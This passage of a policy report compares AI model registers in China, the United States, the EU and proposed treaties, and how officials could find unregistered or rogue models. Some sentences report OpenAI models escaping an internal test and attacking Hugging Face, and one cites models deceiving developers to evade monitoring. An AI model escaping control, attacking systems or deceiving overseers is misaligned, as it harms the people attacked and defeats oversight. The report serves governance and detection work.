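App stores can check many products at once, and they were already doing so before the Interim Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) describes how a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The store told developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China.

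Labelling rules have made these checks more systematic. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) reports that since September 2025, app distribution platforms have had to check whether a new app generates content with AI and whether it labels that content. An app that generates content is an obvious candidate for a filing check. Huawei has added a dedicated review of filings and labels to its store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of apps already in their stores, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Retesting is useful because a developer can change an app's model after the store approves it.

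Websites and mini-programs (small applications that run inside WeChat) do not pass through these stores, so officials rely on online platforms, their own searches and the public to find unregistered ones. Beijing's internet office combines platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and the investigation of tips. Guangdong's office follows technical patrols with human review, visits to companies and formal interviews. The CAC opened a national channel for complaints about AI applications in 2026, and Jiangsu province has its own.

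Xinhua does not explain what the screening software looks for, or how often it flags a lawful service. Software could find a missing filing number by reading a web page. Finding a false number is harder, because someone has to work out which model is producing the answers.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC began a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025. By 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including mini-programs, web applications and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. The targets included face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels.

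TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported eight days earlier that Shanghai's office alone had taken down about 2,700 agents. The office pursued six kinds of violation, including unregistered services and tools that undress people in photographs. If both offices counted agents the same way, Shanghai accounted for about three-quarters of the national total.

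A second campaign began on 30 April 2026 and was due to last four months. This time the first phase explicitly targeted missing filings, along with weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) also lists registration among the subjects inspected. By 6 July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale and taken nine open-source datasets out of circulation. In the second phase, which concentrated on harmful content, they had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and applications by early September.

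These totals mix missing filings with other violations, and the CAC has not published a breakdown, so nobody can calculate from them how many unregistered models officials found. Users can create many agents on a platform that runs a single filed model, and officials may remove an agent because of its picture or its conversation. The 14,000 products therefore don't show that most Chinese AI services were illegal, even though they are more than six times the number of entries on the register in October 2026.

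Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists enforcement cases, including two involving AI services whose companies it does not name. A company in Jiangsu ran two "API relay" websites that passed users' questions to several companies' models. It had not carried out the required safety assessment, so the local office warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. A company in Sichuan offered AI conversation and image generation in a WeChat mini-program without the required labels or safety assessment, and officials ordered it offline.

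The Jiangsu case is the closest to one involving an unregistered service, because the same article of the Interim Measures requires both the safety assessment and the filing, but the notice does not say that the company failed to file. The examples from the campaign's second phase concern fake disaster videos, impersonation, pornographic chatbots and similar content.

Penalties in the two AI cases were mild. McKernon and colleagues wanted fines tied to turnover, but the Jiangsu company received only a warning. For an ordinary business, removal from an app store is probably the stronger threat.

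It is also hard to say how many services officials miss. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that the country had 305 models, about 45% of which had registered, as Bit Wise notes. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of the 60 had registered, about 108 other models would have been missing from the register. Some of those may have been waiting for approval, and others may have been for internal use, which needs no filing.

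### What the register leaves out

The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, as 解 and colleagues explain. A company can train a model more capable than anything on the market and give it to its own engineers without filing. The register also excludes military research, other work that never reaches the public, and services that Chinese companies run only abroad. An internal test like the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026 would not have required a filing under these rules.

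The register rarely shows new versions of a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are very different models, but Qian found them under a single entry called "DeepSeek". Moonshot's releases all appear as "Kimi" and Alibaba's as "Qwen". In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of the more than 1,200 filed services in the register. An official who looked up a service would learn which company was responsible for it, but often not which model it was running.

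This is looser than McKernon and colleagues' rule for model families, which would at least record each new version's name. Chinese developers must reassess a model themselves after an important update, but the public list does not show the result.

The register also does not cover private use of open-weight models. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 and runs it only for personal use offers no public service, so they do not have to file anything.

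### Content control and registration at scale

Critics can fairly call the register an instrument of censorship, because its priorities would make little sense if its main aim were to track dangerous abilities. Whether a service must file depends on its influence over public opinion, and the test gives most weight to political content and discrimination. A modest public chatbot may wait months for approval, even though a powerful model for internal use needs no filing.

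The register also shows that officials can process large numbers of models, contrary to a practical objection to the proposals in other countries. China's provincial and national offices have handled 2,200 entries and tested many of the models before release. They had trouble keeping up in 2024, when a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was considering a simpler procedure for lower-risk models. Filings have since risen more than sixfold, from 190 in August 2024. The lighter track helps because local offices can handle applications that add no new model.

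The two readings are compatible, because the test's content is separate from its procedure. Another government could keep the test accounts and filing numbers but ask about cyberattacks instead of separatism. China's enforcement methods would be harder to borrow, because they work only where companies reach customers through app stores and platforms that already answer to the regulator. If a government extended the duty to register to internal models, there would be no product page to check and no users to complain.

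## American registers of developers and reports

China registers AI services, while the American states that have legislated on frontier AI mostly collect information about the companies that develop the models. The federal government had initially sought information about the models themselves.

### Federal reports on models and clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. A company had to tell the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The company also had to report who owned and held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests.

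The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. If a developer rented the cluster and did not report its training run, the owner still had to report the cluster itself.

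In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them include any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California and New York later used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws, but did not require reports on clusters.

### How California came to regulate companies

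California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a pared-down successor. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It can reach much of the industry because California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

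The law firm ZwillGen lists provisions of SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53, including annual third-party audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has adopted the audits. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has also said her state could require an AI "kill switch".

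SB 53 still covers companies based on the models they train. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

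Both states require frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model. In New York, the report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. These reports amount to a public record of released models, scattered across the companies' websites. They are not required to include a parameter count, a training compute figure or a hash of the weights, so an investigator could use them to learn that a model exists but not to recognise a copy of it.

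### What a developer files in New York

New York went further than California by creating an official list of developers. Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law establishes the register (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

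**Who must file.** From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. The duty can therefore begin before a model is released to the public, earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file. Size is measured by revenue, which is an odd choice because a laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sold anything.

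A company that builds on someone else's model may also fall outside the duty, because the definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing that the company itself used or intends to use. A business that lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model would fall far below 10^26 operations, however much computing the original developer had used.

In its statement, the developer gives every name under which it does business, its main address and the address of each office in New York. A privately held company lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only those who own at least 50%, so it will often have nobody to list. The developer also names three contacts, the first of whom must deal with questions from government bodies.

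The fictional company Quillmere AI could complete this list without mentioning its model Heron 2, which has a full technical entry under the 2024 proposal. An official would learn whom to contact and who profits from the company, but not what it has built.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or any of the reported information changes materially. Because the listed contents describe the company, releasing a new model would not normally trigger a new filing.

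The state divides the cost of running the system among the large developers. It also publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of their contact people. Because the list doesn't name models, a customer could use it to check whether Quillmere has filed, but not to check Heron 2.

The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the section. Because that office can make rules, it could plausibly ask for a list of models, or even hashes of their weights, without a new law.

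The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul had announced its first full-time hire seven weeks earlier. DIGIT will also work with a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, that will test advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety plans.

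### Two sets of penalties

News reports have tended to confuse the penalty for not registering with the much larger fines for other violations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, describes a duty to register "with fines reaching $1 million for a single violation". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the two penalties in separate sections and assigns them to different enforcers.

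| Violation | Who enforces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a statement, or to correct false information in it | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Failing to pay the company's share of the costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking the company's own safety framework | The attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

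A developer that refused to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, had in mind fines large enough to hurt a company the size of Pfizer. In New York, the embarrassment of being missing from a public list may matter more than the fine, at least to a business that sells to banks and government departments.

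The separation may be less strict than the table suggests. The penalty in section 1428 is additional to any other under the Act, and a lawyer could argue that the disclosure statement is a document that the developer must "transmit". If a court agreed, the larger fines would also be available. The section also penalises anyone who runs a "large frontier model" without a filing, although the Act defines only frontier models and large frontier developers. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a special unit for AI cases on 17 November, so these questions may be answered once there is a defendant.

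Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but the attorney general's fines apply only to large developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

The most useful information these laws collect may be about models the public never sees. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model.

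In New York, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it agrees on another schedule with the office. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event, including help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. California has a similar requirement, but developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

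These summaries give officials information about internal models that neither China's register nor the 2024 proposal provides, because both concentrate on what reaches the public. The information is limited, since the developer decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary, and the law does not require an inventory of internal models. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with other evidence.

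Incident reports are due sooner. New York requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York gives developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident leaves out some events that an investigator of rogue models would want to know about. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. A thief could therefore copy Heron 2 and run it quietly for months, and Quillmere might have no duty under the RAISE Act to report the theft. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to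 provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance with safety rules. In the other two states, officials mostly have to accept the company's account in its reports, whereas an auditor who can read internal records might notice a model that the company had left out of its summary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and a possible federal one.

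No agency has to combine all these reports. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help if a company told one state more than another.

### The federal review of 2026

The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models before release. The administration had not published the framework for the review by 13 October, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Outsiders did not know which models the review covered or who had access to the framework. It was also unclear whether a participating developer could share its model with foreign governments.

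Conner regards the system as licensing in practice. A developer may feel unable to refuse a formally voluntary review, especially if the government is also a customer. The review could also give federal officials better technical information than any state receives, because they would be reviewing a particular model before its release.

The voluntary review scheme does little for detection, however. A company's absence from a compulsory register is evidence of a breach, but the developer of a model that has not been through a voluntary review may have broken no rule. Without a published scope, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether officials expected to see the model.

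### Should governments register developers or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for concentrating on developers not only because training compute is a weak measure of danger, but also because the boundaries of a model are hard to define in law. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, and it is often unclear when the result is a new model. Requiring full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule might miss an important change. McKernon and colleagues' 20% rule for updates shows how complicated such rules can become.

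Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in its systems. It would also have to report decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The law would then not need to distinguish new models from altered ones.

Some risks also come from the company and would not appear in a model's entry. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, though each might look acceptable in its own entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, alongside a weaker model that has it.

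They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions do not usually make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison suits a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it fits open-weight models badly because supervising the developer does not control what other people do with their copies.

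Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, including a well-funded laboratory without revenue, which New York's rule misses. They also accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that selects companies by a model's compute and then regulates the company as a whole. The laws in New York and California are close to that design, but also use revenue to select companies.

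A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in so small an industry. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. New York's law addresses the same tactic by counting the revenue of affiliates.

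The main objection to using these registers to find rogue models is that a list of companies cannot identify a model. If an investigator found a server running an unknown system, a model register would let her compare the system's layers or answers with those on record, or check a hash if she had the weights. In New York she would have only a few names and telephone numbers. She could call every company and ask whether the model was theirs, which is feasible with ten companies, but the answers would depend on their honesty and on whether they could recognise an altered copy. If the model's developer had never filed, all ten would truthfully say no, and she still would not know who the developer was.

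Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, supervising the largest companies would still be necessary but no longer enough. They say they have no very good answer for models outside that supervision. Strict rules on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

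The two approaches are easier to combine than they seem from the debate. Defining a new model is difficult, which matters when a filing triggers expensive duties such as a full risk assessment. It matters much less for identification, because a company's software could automatically calculate a hash for every version and send it to the regulator at almost no cost. New York could keep its short statement about the company and add these hashes, using its existing power over the contents of the form.

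### How officials would find a developer that stays silent

New York can easily deal with a famous laboratory that fails to register, because an official can compare the public list with the companies in the news and write to any that are missing. The firms the law covers are large businesses with customers, offices and thousands of potential witnesses.

A less obvious case would be a company that admitted training a large model but said it had used 9 × 10^25 operations. DIGIT would need training logs, cloud invoices or chip records to prove otherwise. The RAISE Act has no section on inspections and does not require cloud companies or chip sellers to report their customers. The attorney general can use her general powers to demand documents in an investigation, but she would first need a reason to suspect the company.

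California's approach also starts with what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence about their risks and government bodies check their claims. The report says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Better evaluation would expose more false claims, but officials cannot check claims that companies have not made. Illinois's auditors can likewise examine only the companies that submit to an audit.

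The remaining source of information is whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, though New York's general employment law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer who knew the true size of a training run could give officials information they cannot get from the register, and would probably be the best source of evidence in the disputed case above.

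DIGIT must also give members of the public a way to report incidents, but it only has to review reports from developers and "may" review the rest. On the reporting form, it must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model. A hospital or small business that was attacked could describe the damage, but it would rarely know whether a frontier model was responsible, let alone whether the model was in internal use. DIGIT does not have to ask for the model's name, which the victim probably would not know either.

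## The European Union's notification duty and proposals for a worldwide register

Unlike New York's register, which lists companies, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify officials of each of their most powerful models. This rule also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. It applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other firms build them into their products. The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks that come from the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm across the European market.

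### What a developer must notify

A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, starting when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve chips well in advance, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations will usually know before training ends, and often before it begins, that its model will meet the condition.

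The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in most cases means a compute figure. Article 52 does not require a hash of the weights or a set of sample answers. Article 53 requires fuller technical documentation, which developers can supply through the Model Documentation Form when the Commission's AI Office asks for it. If Quillmere notified Heron 2, officials would learn that the model existed and could then ask for this documentation.

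A developer can argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands.

The legal test is capability, and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A model trained with less compute can therefore also qualify, which matters for small but strong models such as o1-mini. The developer of such a model would have to decide whether it matched the best in the world, and a company that wanted to avoid notification could easily convince itself that it did not.

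The Commission can designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Officials can therefore designate a model because it is capable and widely used, even if its developer has not notified them and they cannot prove how much compute the developer used.

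A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The separate database of high-risk uses

The AI Act also creates a public database of "high-risk" AI systems, which people often confuse with the list of models. The database is organised by use and covers systems for purposes such as marking pupils' work, managing employees or helping the police. A company that built an exam-marking tool on Heron 2 would register the tool and its purpose. Hundreds of entries could depend on the same model, and a powerful model with no high-risk use would not appear.

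Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission now expects to set up this database only in the second half of 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but did not postpone the separate article on registration. Henning points out that companies may therefore have had to register since 2 August 2026 in a database that does not exist. But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so it is hard to say which systems the duty would cover in the meantime.

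### What was in force by December 2026

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

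The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Zhang Ying, 2026), a legal commentary on unreleased AI models. The AI Office must therefore have at least a working list of its own.

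It is unclear whether the Commission had published the official list by December 2026, or how many notifications it had received. Article 52 sets no deadline for publication. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Until there is a complete public list, a customer or journalist cannot treat a model's absence from it as a sign of a breach. Even then, some older models could be absent because they have a longer deadline.

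The office also has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Commission employ at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

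### A developer that says nothing

Suppose Quillmere is an American company with no office in Europe. It trains Heron 2 with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the European threshold, and sells access to European businesses without notifying anyone.

The first clue would probably be the model's performance. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores has an average error of a factor of 2.2, so it would put Heron 2 between 5.5 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 operations, entirely above the threshold. The method would be much less useful for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, because the range would run from 6.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, which includes values below the threshold. Outside estimates can therefore expose a developer that fails to give notice of a frontier model, but not one whose model is only slightly over the threshold.

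Missing paperwork is another clue. A foreign developer of such a model must appoint a representative in the EU before offering it there, and must publish a summary of the content used in training. AIAL, a Dublin research group on AI accountability, already checks for these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group notes that this might be lawful if Luna is the base model for Sol. Because 20 summaries are already missing, another missing summary would hardly make Quillmere stand out.

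Other people could report the company. The Commission has opened three channels, which Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) describes:

- Any person or company can use a general complaint tool. A rival laboratory has a commercial motive to do so and enough expertise to guess what Heron 2 cost to train, though it also has a motive to exaggerate.
- Firms that build products on a model have their own channel. A software company in Hamburg is entitled to documentation from Quillmere and could complain if none arrived, but it would rarely know the training compute.
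- People who work with AI developers, and who may know the true compute figure, can report breaches confidentially.

The scientific panel could combine such evidence in a qualified alert, which must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons for the suspicion. The panel has no inspectors of its own, so it too would depend on test scores, published research and tips.

Once the Commission suspected Quillmere, it could proceed as follows:

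1. The AI Office asks Quillmere for information and documents. Refusing to answer is itself punishable, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.
2. If the answers are inadequate, the office tests Heron 2 itself and can demand deeper access than a customer gets.
3. The Commission designates the model, relying on the compute figure or on the wider criteria.
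4. It requires Quillmere to reduce the risks or, if necessary, to stop offering the model in the EU.
5. It fines the company. With a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million, compared with $365,000 for a whole year without a filing in New York.

Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could be difficult, so the threat of losing European customers may matter more. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that officials could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would work on Heron 2, because Quillmere runs it on its own servers, but not on a model with published weights.

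All this assumes that Heron 2 is on sale. If Quillmere kept it for its own researchers, there would be no customers or test scores, and the duty might not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang considers this a serious gap, because OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. But developers must notify as soon as they know a model will pass the threshold, which makes little sense unless the duty covers some models that are still in training.

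The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows the gap by explaining that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system for its own use. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A company that used Heron 2 every day to write its software would probably have to notify the Commission, but one that was still testing it could argue that it did not have to.

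The Hugging Face attack suggests that the Commission may learn little about such models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the attack from a company's blog post, Yicai reports.

### Proposals for a worldwide register

A laboratory that offers nothing in Europe does not have to notify the Commission. Proposals for an international register would cover such a laboratory through its chips, which it needs even if it has no customers.

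The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a fairly light version of a worldwide register. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its own government or an international body. The company supplying the computing power would confirm that the notification existed before giving the developer access. At first, the requirement would cover only large training runs. Unlike the European rule, this arrangement adds a second party with records of the run. It works less well when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer would be confirming its own notification.

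The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, and would need a register to enforce the ban. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to human survival. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), had the similar aim of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

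| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed, but monitored |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Fine-tuning with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Registered and monitored |

These limits are very low. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 38 times the permitted maximum, and the 2023 US executive order required reports only on clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s. The 16-chip threshold follows from the limits on training. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations but about five years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore do some work that should have been monitored, but could hardly break the ban by itself.

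Member states would declare their clusters to a technical body set up by the coalition. They would have to gather the chips in declared facilities, where the body could monitor their use. A member that suspected another of hiding a site could request an inspection of it. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect governments to settle many details outside the treaty. They cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which left the specifics of inspection to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

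The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would transfer to chips fairly well. A plant declares what it had at the start of a period, what arrived and what left, and inspectors compare the expected remainder with what they find. A data centre might start with 10,000 H100s, receive 2,000 and scrap 500. If inspectors then counted 11,470 chips instead of 11,500, the missing 30 would be enough for a cluster that should have been registered. But inspectors would also have to check what the chips were computing. Somebody who wants to make a bomb from declared plutonium normally has to remove it, which leaves a shortfall, whereas a chip can spend a month on a banned training run without leaving its rack. Counting chips also would not detect weights that somebody trained before the treaty and copied to a disk.

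### Objections to an international register

The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that governments may regard inspections as interference in their domestic affairs. The NPT is only a limited precedent for such inspections, because it does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Under the draft, both countries would have to accept more intrusion into their AI industries than they accept into their nuclear arsenals.

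Supporters have a better precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member and allows inspections of suspected sites at short notice. States have been willing to sign these terms, but no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Espionage is a harder problem. McKernon and colleagues could leave data centre locations out of their national registry, but international inspectors would need them to make visits. The number of chips in a military data centre might also reveal its purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests technical methods that would let a rival confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it, and data centres that the parties build and guard together. It also warns that the confidentiality features in current chips would probably not withstand every attack by a state. Governments might accept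 that risk for commercial models before they accepted it for military ones.

Countries that stay out could rent computing power to developers from countries that join. The usual reply is that chip supply is easy to control because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and reserve large-scale computing for certified developers. These limits would restrain a small country that depends on imports, though it could keep using chips it had already bought. They would restrain China or the United States much less, and without both of them the draft would be unlikely to work.

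Developers covered by the treaty could also split a training run across many clusters, each too small to require registration. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, estimates that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to exceed 10^25 operations this way, and proposes tightening the registration rule.

As technology improves, a fixed threshold catches too many models under a notification duty and permits too much under a ban. The European figure of 10^25 reflects the technology of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not then committed to doing so. If it does nothing, its small staff will spend more of their time on models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would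 solve that problem but would also remove the presumption of systemic risk for models that may still be dangerous.

The coalition would have to keep lowering the ban's compute limit to hold capabilities where they were. At the rate of improvement that McKernon and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 operations could, two years after the treaty was signed, produce a model that would have needed six to eight times as many operations at signing. Renegotiating the treaty each time would be too slow, but a technical body with the power to lower the limit could outlaw training that member states had expected to remain legal when they joined.

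## Identifying a model from its answers

An investigator who finds an unknown AI service can often reach it only through a chat window or a programming interface (API). She has to identify the model from its answers before she can look it up in a register.

Asking a model what it is seldom identifies it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, asked dozens of models to identify themselves. Few gave the right name, and only one, a small model from Mistral, gave its exact version. SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3 and openchat_3.5 as ChatGPT, probably because their developers trained them on output from OpenAI's models.

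Questions about preferences work better for identifying a model. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked four models to choose one African animal from a list of six, and repeated the question 20 times. No model chose the buffalo or the rhino.

| Model | Giraffe | Elephant | Zebra | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
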